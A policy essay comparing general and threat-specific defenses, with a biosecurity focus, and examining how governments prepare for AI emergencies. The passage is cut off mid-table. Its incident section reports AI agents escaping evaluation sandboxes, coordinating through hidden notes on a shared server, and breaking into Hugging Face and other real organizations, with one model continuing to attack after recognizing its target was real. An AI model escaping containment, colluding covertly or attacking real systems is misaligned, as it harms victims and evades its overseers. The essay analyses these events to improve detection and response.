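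## Defenses against named threats and defenses against any threat

A water company whose crews can run the pumps by hand is better prepared for a cyberattack, a faulty update or a fire in the control room. Manual operation is a threat-agnostic defense, which means it works against many threats, including ones nobody has identified. A threat-specific defense works against one named threat. For example, a filter that blocks one kind of malicious command helps only against attacks that use it. Few governments or operators can afford as much of both kinds of defense as they want.

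### A small model of the choice

Suppose three threats account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the harm a country expects. A specific defense stops 80% of the harm from the largest threat and does nothing about the others. A general defense at the same price stops half of the harm from each. The share of all harm that a defense removes is:

s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃

Here s is each threat's share of the harm and r is the fraction of that share that the defense stops. The specific defense removes 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the harm, and the general one removes 50%. If the largest threat accounted for 80% of the harm, the specific defense would remove 64% and the general one would still remove 50%. The two are equal when the largest threat's share is 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

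Planners seldom know each threat's share of the harm. Uncertainty about the size of the largest threat does not change the average result. If its share is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, the specific defense removes either 32% or 64% of the harm, which still averages 48%. Choosing the wrong threat reduces the benefit much more. Suppose one threat carries 80% of the harm and the other two carry 10% each, but planners are unsure which is the large one. A specific defense removes 64% of the harm if it targets the large threat and 8% if it targets a small one. Planners who choose correctly 70% of the time remove about 47% on average, and they have to be right 75% of the time to match the general defense.

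AI makes it harder to predict which threats will matter. Tests before release miss some abilities, and Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that models could later gain others from restricted data, such as unpublished data on pathogens. Bengio and colleagues also find that targeted measures are hard to design when nobody knows which risks are most likely or most serious.

Attackers who switch methods weaken the specific defense further. In the original example, that defense stops attacks that would cause 48% of the harm. If half of those attackers turn to another method and do as much damage with it, the reduction falls to 24%. The general defense still removes 50% of the harm, because attackers gain nothing by switching among the three methods. This advantage applies only to deliberate attacks, since natural epidemics and accidents do not switch methods.

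Buying both defenses removes 74% of the original harm, leaving 6% from the first threat, 15% from the second and 5% from the third. The specific defense adds 24 percentage points to what the general one removes. That is half of what it would remove alone, but it may still be worth buying if it is cheap. Much also depends on whether any real defense works equally well against every threat. Biology is a good place to check because it has both kinds of defense and researchers have tested many of them.

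### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that build it to order. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how suppliers screen these orders. Software compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches for review. Suppliers also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), screening developed after scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and companies did it voluntarily for years.

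Software that looks for resemblance to known threats can miss a dangerous protein that AI has redesigned to look different. Researchers at Microsoft and several partners tested this on computers, and thousands of redesigned variants got past the screening tools, according to Microsoft's page on *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). Before publishing, the team worked with toolmakers on patches. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that average detection rose to 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

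In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched tools a harder test. They cut 5,505 redesigned sequences into about 700,000 fragments and checked whether the tools still recognized them. Two tools did so reliably, even with fragments much shorter than the 2024 US guidance covered. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The team shares the detailed results only with approved applicants.

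These repairs work only while dangerous sequences still resemble something on a list. Current design tools seem largely unable to make working proteins different enough to evade screening, and a laboratory study with harmless proteins supports this. This limitation may not last, and *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that progress in protein design will gradually undermine screening. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a sequence does, starting with toxins. This would make screening less dependent on named threats, but Wittmann's group reports that no such tool is ready for use.

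Screening is cheap compared with most defenses. At least one automated system is free, so much of the remaining cost is staff time spent on flagged orders and customer checks. The larger problem is getting enough suppliers to screen well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of the funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. A malicious buyer who could try again after each refusal would probably succeed before long, so suppliers have to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them.

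On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the first US DNA screening policy with verification and penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use software that the standards agency NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

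The policy still does not cover private buyers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, but Congress has not passed it. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules on market access could spread screening further than diplomacy would.

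*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, gives three American specialists' views on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST has the money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, though he finds some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that people can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

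### Vaccines for known pathogens

A vaccine for a known pathogen can protect almost perfectly against it. During the Ebola epidemic in Guinea in 2015, researchers vaccinated the contacts of each new patient, and those people's contacts, either at once or after three weeks. From the tenth day on, nobody in the groups vaccinated at once fell ill, compared with 16 people in the delayed groups. The world now keeps an emergency stockpile of about 500,000 doses, which costs about $50 million to fill at roughly $100 a dose.

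That vaccine protects against only one species of the virus. In September 2022 a related species, Sudan virus, broke out in Uganda and killed at least 55 people. The first doses of an experimental vaccine arrived in December, after the last patient had left the hospital. When Sudan virus returned in January 2025, health workers began a vaccine trial within four days, because the doses and the trial plan were ready. The vaccine itself was no more general than before, but being able to start a trial that quickly would help against many diseases.

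### Looking for anything unusual in sewage

Most wastewater monitoring uses PCR, a test that finds one chosen genetic sequence. PCR is quick and cheap for known targets, but *Metagenomics*, by the US biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, compares it to searching a document for a single word. Untargeted sequencing instead reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, and software looks for viruses that should not be there. SecureBio is particularly worried about a "stealth" virus that, like a faster-spreading HIV, infects a great many people before anybody falls ill.

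Sewage contains so much other material that laboratories have to read billions of fragments to find a few that matter. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites an experiment in which fewer than 0.6% of the sequences came from viruses, even after researchers had filtered out solids and bacteria. Even among the viruses in sewage, most infect bacteria or plants.

The largest pilot is CASPER, a network of US laboratories and treatment plants that SecureBio helped form. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes its first data release, which covers 1,206 samples from 27 sites. In March 2026, SecureBio (2026) reported 21 detections of measles, the first from a single case in an area of more than a million people. The network does not know how many cases it missed. Its fastest warning took seven days from sample to health department, and it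 thinks it could cut this to three with enough money. If infections double every four days, saving those four days would halve the number of people infected by the time the warning arrives.

Measles is a known virus, so these results are better evidence of sensitivity than of an ability to recognize something new. Software can look for a familiar virus with unfamiliar material attached, which would reveal some engineered pathogens. A virus with no known relatives is harder to spot, and SecureBio was still developing methods to do so in 2025. Experts also have to judge alarms, although AI models now handle the clear cases and have cut that work by about 80%.

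Sequencing costs have fallen far enough to make a national system affordable. The NAO, as SecureBio's detection team was then called, estimated the price at under $1,000 per billion pairs of sequences, an eighth of its figure two years before. A $3 million grant paid for a year of expansion, with a target of three large sequencing runs a week. Sampling aircraft toilets may be more efficient. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, describes work with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which human viruses made up a much larger share of the material in airplane wastewater than in city sewage. But CASPER is still a research network that depends on grants, and a warning does little good unless somebody is ready to act on it.

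### Masks, cleaner air and ultraviolet light

Physical barriers to infection work without anyone identifying the pathogen. A well-fitting N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch, whatever they contain. Populations get less protection because many people wear masks badly or not at all. In a trial with about 340,000 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh, free masks and persistent encouragement raised mask wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 infections fell by about 9%. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, so it probably understates what respirators could do for people with a strong reason to wear them.

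Stockpiles need to be large and regularly maintained. Equipping 50 million essential workers with one disposable respirator a day for six months takes about nine billion respirators, which would cost $4.5 billion at 50 cents each. Reusable rubber respirators at around $30 each would cost $1.5 billion, plus replacement filters, and would take up much less space. The United States distributed about 85 million N95s from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not replace them. It entered 2020 with about 12 million, although officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion.

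People have to do less to benefit from cleaner indoor air. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles, and in a room with a steady source of infection, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the amount of infectious material people breathe in. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region found at least 74% fewer COVID-19 infections among students in the 316 rooms with mechanical ventilation. The ventilation was not randomly assigned, so those schools may have differed in other ways. Portable filters cost a few hundred dollars a room, while new ducts in an old building can cost many times more. The American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for infection control in 2023, but building owners have to follow it only where a code or contract requires it.

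Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, kills microbes in the air while people are in the room. People can stay because the outermost layer of skin and the surface of the eye absorb most of the light before it can reach and damage living cells. British researchers released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber that already had three air changes an hour. Five lamps cut the level of live bacteria by 98.4%, as much as adding 184 air changes an hour would have.

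Such results may not carry over to daily life, where people catch infections in many rooms. In a randomized trial in four Australian aged-care homes, the rate of respiratory infections was about 9% lower with germicidal ultraviolet units, a difference that could have been due to chance. Far-ultraviolet lamps also produce some ozone, so rooms that use them need ventilation. The lamps cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars each, and most public buildings have none.

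Modest defenses can still stop an epidemic in combination, because it shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose a new virus passes from each patient to three others. Masks that cut transmission by 30% would lower that number to 2.1. Cleaner air that cuts it by another 40% would lower it to 1.26, and isolating the sick, if that cuts it by a further 25%, would lower it to 0.95. None of the three would stop the outbreak alone. A virus as contagious as measles, with 12 or more infections per patient, would keep spreading despite all three. They would also do little against a disease that spreads through food or mosquitoes, so even these general defenses work only against a certain class of threats.

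### Vaccines from a common platform

A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines that developers can reuse for different diseases. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for making one of the pathogen's proteins. For a new virus, a developer changes the instructions but keeps most of the manufacturing process. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. Volunteers got the first doses in March, and American regulators authorized the vaccine in December. In the main trial of the similar Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 43,000 participants, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group got COVID-19, an efficacy of 95%.

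Design took days, while trials and production took most of a year, so AI would have to shorten those later stages. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, wants a vaccine ready for initial use 100 days after scientists identify a new threat. In an unchecked outbreak, infections that double every week would multiply about 20,000-fold in that time, so masks and clean air would have to limit infections until the vaccine was ready.

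The platform is also not fully general. Scientists need to know which part of the pathogen to target, and every HIV vaccine design tried over four decades has failed. Toner suggests work on a universal influenza vaccine and on antiviral drugs that act against many viruses, alongside factories that can quickly expand production. These would need years of steady funding, but in August 2025 the US health department began shutting down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

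### General defenses outside biology

Other fields have few defenses as broad as clean air, but many reserves help when a specific function is lost, whatever the cause.

| Reserve | Causes it can cover | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | Ransomware, fire, a faulty update | Criminals publish stolen data |
| Food stocks | Crop failure, closed ports, broken delivery software | Shortages that outlast the stock |
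| Fuel and generators | A blackout of any origin | Damage to the equipment that needs the power |
| Cash | Failure of card networks, banks or electricity | Fraud, and shops that no longer take cash |
| Trained local people | Almost any emergency that cuts a town off | Tasks that need rare skills or parts |

During a blackout across Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, card payments failed in many places, but people with banknotes could still buy food and water. The blackout was an accident on the grid, but cash would have been just as useful after a cyberattack. Soon afterward, the Dutch central bank advised households to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days. Finland stores at least six months' supply of grain, and International Energy Agency members that import oil must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports.

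Local capacity to act is harder to store, because skills need practice and a town may have nobody whose job is to organize it. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, neighbors and relatives rescued roughly three-quarters of the people trapped in collapsed buildings, because they were already there. A town with its own well, a doctor and people who can use a radio has a similar advantage if an attack disables the networks that outside help depends on.

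These reserves do not prevent the original attack, and they help little against harm that leaves every service running. A stock of grain does not help a fraud victim or voters who believe a fake recording. The general defense in the model may not exist for such threats, and governments have to rely on specific defenses such as transfer limits and identity checks.

### The objection that general preparedness is vague

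Critics of general preparedness say that nobody can tell when a country has enough of it. A vaccine program has a disease, a number of doses and a group of patients who want it, while "readiness for anything" gives no basis for deciding how much to spend. General preparedness is also easy to cut, because no one can name the disaster that the cut will worsen. In 2006 California began spending more than $200 million on three mobile hospitals, 50 million respirators and 2,400 ventilators. It stopped maintaining them in 2011 to save less than $6 million a year, and in 2020 it had to buy masks and ventilators during a global shortage.

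Emergency planners use all-hazards planning. They start with tasks common to many disasters, such as warning the public, moving patients and restoring power, and add separate plans only where a hazard needs something special. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 36 capabilities that the government wanted local responders to have and found that 30 applied to both terrorist attacks and natural disasters.

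This answers the charge of vagueness if planners set a measurable target for each task. Anyone can check whether every hospital worker has a reusable respirator that fits, or whether a laboratory can report an unknown virus within five days, but no one can audit "prepare for pandemics." Measurable targets don't prevent cuts, since California cut its stock of respirators even though they were easy to count. Defenses that people use every day are probably safer from cuts, because people notice when they disappear. Clean air reduces ordinary colds and influenza, and hospitals can use and replenish a stock of masks before it expires. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan favor biological defenses that help whether or not AI is behind the danger. Such defenses can also win support from people who have no interest in AI.

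Calling a plan "all-hazards" can also hide the fact that it neglects a particular threat. A hospital that has practiced for fires, floods and crashes may still have no plan for a disease that infects its own staff, and its usual response of bringing in more people would spread the disease. Some defenses against specific threats are cheap or effective enough to be worth buying in any case. DNA screening, for example, costs little and can prevent an attack that masks and vaccines could only limit.

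## How governments prepare for and respond to AI emergencies

When an attack gets past a country's defenses, somebody has to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to isolate a network, shut down an AI model or call in emergency staff. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company. The incident showed how well companies and governments could handle the first of these steps.

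### The escape from OpenAI's tests

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but all the agents could reach one server that supplied software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May agents began leaving notes for one another on that server and reached the internet through it. On July 11, agents looking for answers to their test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents found the notes and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

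OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams saw the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it by July 8, and agents got back onto the internet the same day. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen six weeks earlier.

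KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its systems on July 19, linked it to the breach the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. By then someone had already alerted the FBI, according to Reuters' sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

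The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which the company's models broke into real organizations. Anthropic identified the cases on July 24, began notifying the victims on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed the break-in.

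Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a misconfiguration gave the models internet access while their prompts told them they had none. The company has an interest in that explanation, and one older model kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real. Whatever the cause, one break-in went unnoticed for about three months.

In August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI disclosed more escapes by AI agents on the same day (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). AISI had now had the kind of incident that the British government would probably ask it to help with. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) described an Australian investigation into an agent that had written files to an internal government server.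 In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had interfered with government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reports.

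The threshold for reporting is high. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the July attack met that test. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and the Institute for Law & AI finds it "far from clear" whether any of the three required a report.

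Even if SB 53 had applied, its 15-day reporting deadline would have been too late for an emergency response. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, so the report would have been due by August 4, three weeks after the intrusion ended. The law sets a 24-hour deadline only when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, CalMatters reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) says California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about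 serious incidents, and treats how to sort incident reports as one of the state's main design choices.

A lower reporting threshold would not necessarily overwhelm officials. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a duty to report every unauthorized entry into someone else's system would produce few reports. The number could reach thousands if the duty covered every attempt to get around a restriction, because agents often probe their limits during tests.

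California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the bill text. Companies may report more candidly as a result, but other defenders learn less. The public can also report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice suggests reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. But the act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. An unreleased research model led the Hugging Face attack, so a company could argue that the reporting duty did not apply. Britain has no equivalent law for AI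 developers and relies mostly on their cooperation with AISI.

### Who can act, and under what law

The table follows an emergency from the first warning to the final review.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | State reporting laws; voluntary reports to CISA and the FBI | Voluntary reports to AISI and the NCSC | AI Office, under the AI Act | Developers may not notice, and many incidents fall below the thresholds |
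| Verification | CAISI's experts; FBI search warrants | AISI and the NCSC; police warrants | AI Office can demand information and test models | Much of the evidence is in developers' private logs |
| Declaration | President, under the National Emergencies Act or Stafford Act | Ministers, under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Mostly national governments | Some definitions assume physical damage |
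| Command | FBI and CISA for cyberattacks; FEMA for disasters | COBR, the cabinet's crisis committee, and a lead department | Council crisis arrangements; EU-CyCLONe, a network of cyber agencies | Leadership is unclear when one AI failure affects several sectors |
| Action | Export controls; Communications Act of 1934 | Emergency regulations; Communications Act 2003 | AI Office can restrict or recall a model | Nobody can recall copies on private computers |
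| Public communication | FEMA's alert system | Emergency Alerts | National alert systems | Networks may be down, and fakes may circulate |
| Recovery | Stafford Act aid | Case-by-case support | Cybersecurity Reserve of private responders | Little standing aid for purely digital losses |
| Review | Congress and agency investigations | Public inquiries | Reviews by ENISA, the cybersecurity agency | No independent investigator dedicated to AI |

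In July, even Hugging Face, an AI company, had difficulty with verification. It tried to analyze the attack logs with two Anthropic models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware. A government response team could avoid this delay by arranging vetted access in advance or by keeping an open-weight model on its own machines.

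Most emergency laws can apply to AI emergencies without mentioning AI, because they depend on the damage rather than the cause. Britain's emergency law covers threats of serious damage to human welfare, including disruption of communications and supplies of money. The narrower American definition of a "major disaster" covers natural catastrophes, and fires, floods and explosions of any cause, so an attack that only stopped benefit payments would not qualify. The president could still declare an "emergency," which normally brings less aid.

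Governments can already take a public model offline quickly when its developer cooperates. In June 2026, US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days, Tom's Hardware reports. Such an order would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It also might not stop a developer from running a model internally, as OpenAI was doing in July.

Shutting down networks is a much blunter measure. The US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency, but wire networks only in war or under threat of war, and it is unclear how the act applies to the internet. In Britain, a minister can order the regulator to suspend a telecommunications provider to protect public safety or national security. Either step could cut off hospitals and stop defenders from receiving software patches. Asking a cloud company to suspend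 particular accounts would do less damage, and officials could agree on contacts and procedures with the largest companies beforehand.

Governments need to be able to send public warnings quickly and correct false ones quickly. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones a false alert of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to retract it through the same channel. During a delay like that, an attacker could use voice-cloning tools to spread fake announcements from officials. Governments therefore need a channel that people already know how to check.

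Money for recovery may depend on the intent behind the damage. The U.S. federal program that backs terrorism insurance covers acts by "an individual or individuals" trying to coerce the public or influence the government. Damage from an AI agent searching for test answers would presumably not be covered. Britain improvised in 2025 by guaranteeing a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after a cyberattack stopped the carmaker's production.

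Reviews rely heavily on companies' cooperation. OpenAI published a technical report prepared with outside advisers, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behavior. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on July 31, but a committee's minority cannot issue subpoenas. The US used to have a Cyber Safety Review Board for major incidents, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies.

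### What has changed since 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) is an early assessment of whether the US government could handle AI emergencies. It examines three scenarios: a company loses control of an AI system that speeds up AI research, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, and people bypass an open-weight model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it considers whether officials would detect the threat, warn someone with authority, and respond in time.

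One study found weaknesses at every stage of the government's preparation for and response to AI emergencies. Companies had to give the government the results of formal safety tests, but a researcher who noticed something alarming outside such a test had no duty to report it. An official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why it mattered. The study recommended regular interviews with AI company employees, an expert hotline, resident inspectors, a preparedness office, written plans and drills.

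Some of this has happened, mostly outside Congress. President Trump revoked the federal reporting rules in January 2025, and the three state laws have partly replaced them. Cal OES's portal serves some of the functions of a hotline. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told agencies to include AI in their incident-response plans. Congress has not created a preparedness office or put government inspectors inside AI companies.

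The July attack supports Wasil and colleagues' view that employees will often see danger first. It also shows that a warning can stall inside the company before it reaches any official. Interviews might have revealed what the OpenAI team saw in May, if the interviewer had happened to speak to that team.

Their assessment is weakest on how to respond after a model's weights have spread. For the theft and open-weight scenarios, they discuss prevention instead of response, because nobody can recall the weights once they have spread. But that is when a government most needs a plan to protect hospitals, warn laboratories and check suspicious DNA orders.

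### Plans, staff and exercises

National risk registers influence what planners prepare for. Britain's 2023 register described 89 acute risks and listed AI separately among "chronic" risks, which build up over time. Acute risks come with a reasonable worst-case scenario that local planners can use to decide how many beds or generators they need. A general entry on AI gives them no basis for such estimates. Some harms from AI, such as a cyberattack on the electricity grid, would still fall under existing entries. Wasil and colleagues noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

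The main American agencies lost staff as the threat grew. CISA shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to roughly 2,400 by the end of the year. FEMA, which manages disasters, fell from about 25,800 employees to 23,350 between January and June 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office. States have tried to fill some of the gap. In August 2026, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced a program to help state agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators detect and respond to cyberattacks.

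CISA ran its first tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours talking through a security incident in an AI-enabled system. About 150 people took part in a second exercise that year, set in the financial sector. CISA used the two sessions to write a guide, published in January 2025, on what information companies and agencies should share during an incident. Sharing remains voluntary, and a discussion among willing participants can't show whether a company would promptly share information in a real incident.

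Think tanks have tested more extreme events. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, players act as the president's national security advisers. In an exercise about cyberattacks by AI agents, the players' choices depended heavily on whether a foreign state, criminals or an uncontrolled AI system was responsible. In another game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. After 43 sessions, its facilitators reported that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. Facilitators' impressions of volunteers in a game are more useful for finding questions a plan has missed than for predicting what leaders would do.

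An exercise also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 with about 950 participants and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations. A useful AI drill could be modeled on the July 2026 incident, starting with a victim who does not know whose agents are attacking and a developer that has not noticed the attack. Organizers could repeat the drill a year later to check whether the problems it exposed had been fixed.

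### Emergencies without a first day

Some AI shocks would build up over months, and officials might never declare an emergency. Suppose a benefits office can process 10,000 claims a week and usually receives 9,000. Layoffs raise the number to 12,000 for half a year. The backlog grows by 2,000 a week to 52,000, and a new claimant then waits more than five weeks. When claims return to normal, the office can clear only 1,000 backlogged claims a week, so it needs another year to catch up. If it had been able to process 10 percent more claims from the start, the backlog would have reached 26,000 and cleared in 13 weeks instead of 52.

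During the pandemic, in spring 2020, more than six million Americans filed new unemployment claims in a single week. The previous record was 695,000, set in 1982. States loosened their checks to pay people faster, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion. AI-related job losses would probably come more slowly, but fraudsters now have better tools for creating fake claimants.

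In May, the California Governor's Office (2026) ordered agencies to track AI's effects on employment and look for early signs of job losses. It gave officials 180 days to recommend changes to the state law that requires employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. These notices can warn a benefits office of a surge in claims, but they don't cover people whom companies never hire.

Machine-written claims create a similar queue in courts and agencies, because a claim that takes minutes to generate can take an official hours to assess. In 2017, before modern chatbots, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million generated by one college student. By late 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than 500 court cases involving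 AI-invented material, such as nonexistent precedents. His count includes only cases in which somebody noticed, and it does not measure the extra workload from genuine filings written by AI.

Fees and automated checks, the obvious defenses, can hurt honest claimants. Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunals in 2013, and claims fell by about two-thirds. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they kept people from getting justice. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system to detect unemployment fraud and wrongly accused about 40,000 people. An agency takes much less risk if it uses software to group duplicates and find missing documents, and has people decide who gets paid and who is accused.

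### Powers that outlast the emergency

Governments can use emergency powers for unrelated purposes or keep them after the danger has passed. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Within weeks, police used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest during a UN summit. The emergency lasted almost two years, and a new law then made versions of several of its powers permanent. Governments are especially tempted to misuse powers over networks. The advocacy group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, elections or conflicts.

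American rules make an emergency hard to end. A president can renew one every year, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to build a border wall after Congress had refused most of the money. Congress voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the measure.

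Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has tighter limits. Emergency regulations lapse unless both houses of Parliament approve them within seven days, and they expire after at most 30 days, though ministers can then make new ones. But no government has used the Act's emergency powers. During COVID-19, ministers relied on public health law and a new act, which gave Parliament fewer chances to object. Strict limits in one law may therefore lead a government to use other laws with weaker limits.

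AI increases the risk that governments will abuse emergency powers, because the evidence for an emergency may be secret or too technical for a court to assess quickly. Governments are also large customers of AI companies and could use a safety order to punish one that refuses their terms. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give a worrying example of control over the industry: the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They also fear that each new dual-use technology would bring new restrictions, until what began as an exception had permanently expanded state power.

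Legislatures can narrow an early overreaction. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an early version of a Senate bill would have banned all online information about making bombs. The final law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime through their instructions. Narrowing the bill took time that officials would not have during a spreading attack.

Leaving governments without emergency powers is also dangerous, because a president without a specific law may stretch an old one. A better law would let officials suspend a named model or data center for a few days, require them to give a court their evidence, and require a legislative vote for any extension. Under such a law, Fable 5's 18-day suspension would have needed at least one vote. A company would also find it easier to obey quickly if it knew when the order would end and where it could appeal.

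## Why too little is spent on resilience, and who funds it

Emergency drills, spare pump controllers and extra staff for a benefits office cost money long before anyone needs them, and part of the benefit goes to others. A hospital that keeps intruders out also protects the clinics that share its patient records, but the clinics don't pay it for that. If the clinics don't secure their own computers, the hospital has less reason to spend on security, because intruders could still reach the records through the clinics.

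### How neighbors lower the value of protection

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, showed how this can leave everybody unprotected. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of a direct break-in that would cost it $100 million, and protection would remove that risk completely. Among protected neighbors, the firm should pay up to $1 million for it. Now give the firm an unprotected neighbor that has a 20% chance of infecting it through a shared network. In one case out of five the firm would suffer the loss anyway, so protection is worth only $0.8 million. In general the firm should pay up to:

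p × L × (1 − q)^k

Here p is the chance of a direct break-in, L is the loss, k is the number of unprotected neighbors, and q is the chance of infection from each one. With ten unprotected neighbors, protection is worth about $0.11 million.

If q is 20%, neighbors are far more dangerous than the outside world. In their computer example, Kunreuther and Heal assume that q is no higher than p, which greatly weakens the effect.

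| Unprotected neighbors | Value of protection if q is 20% | Value of protection if q is 1% |
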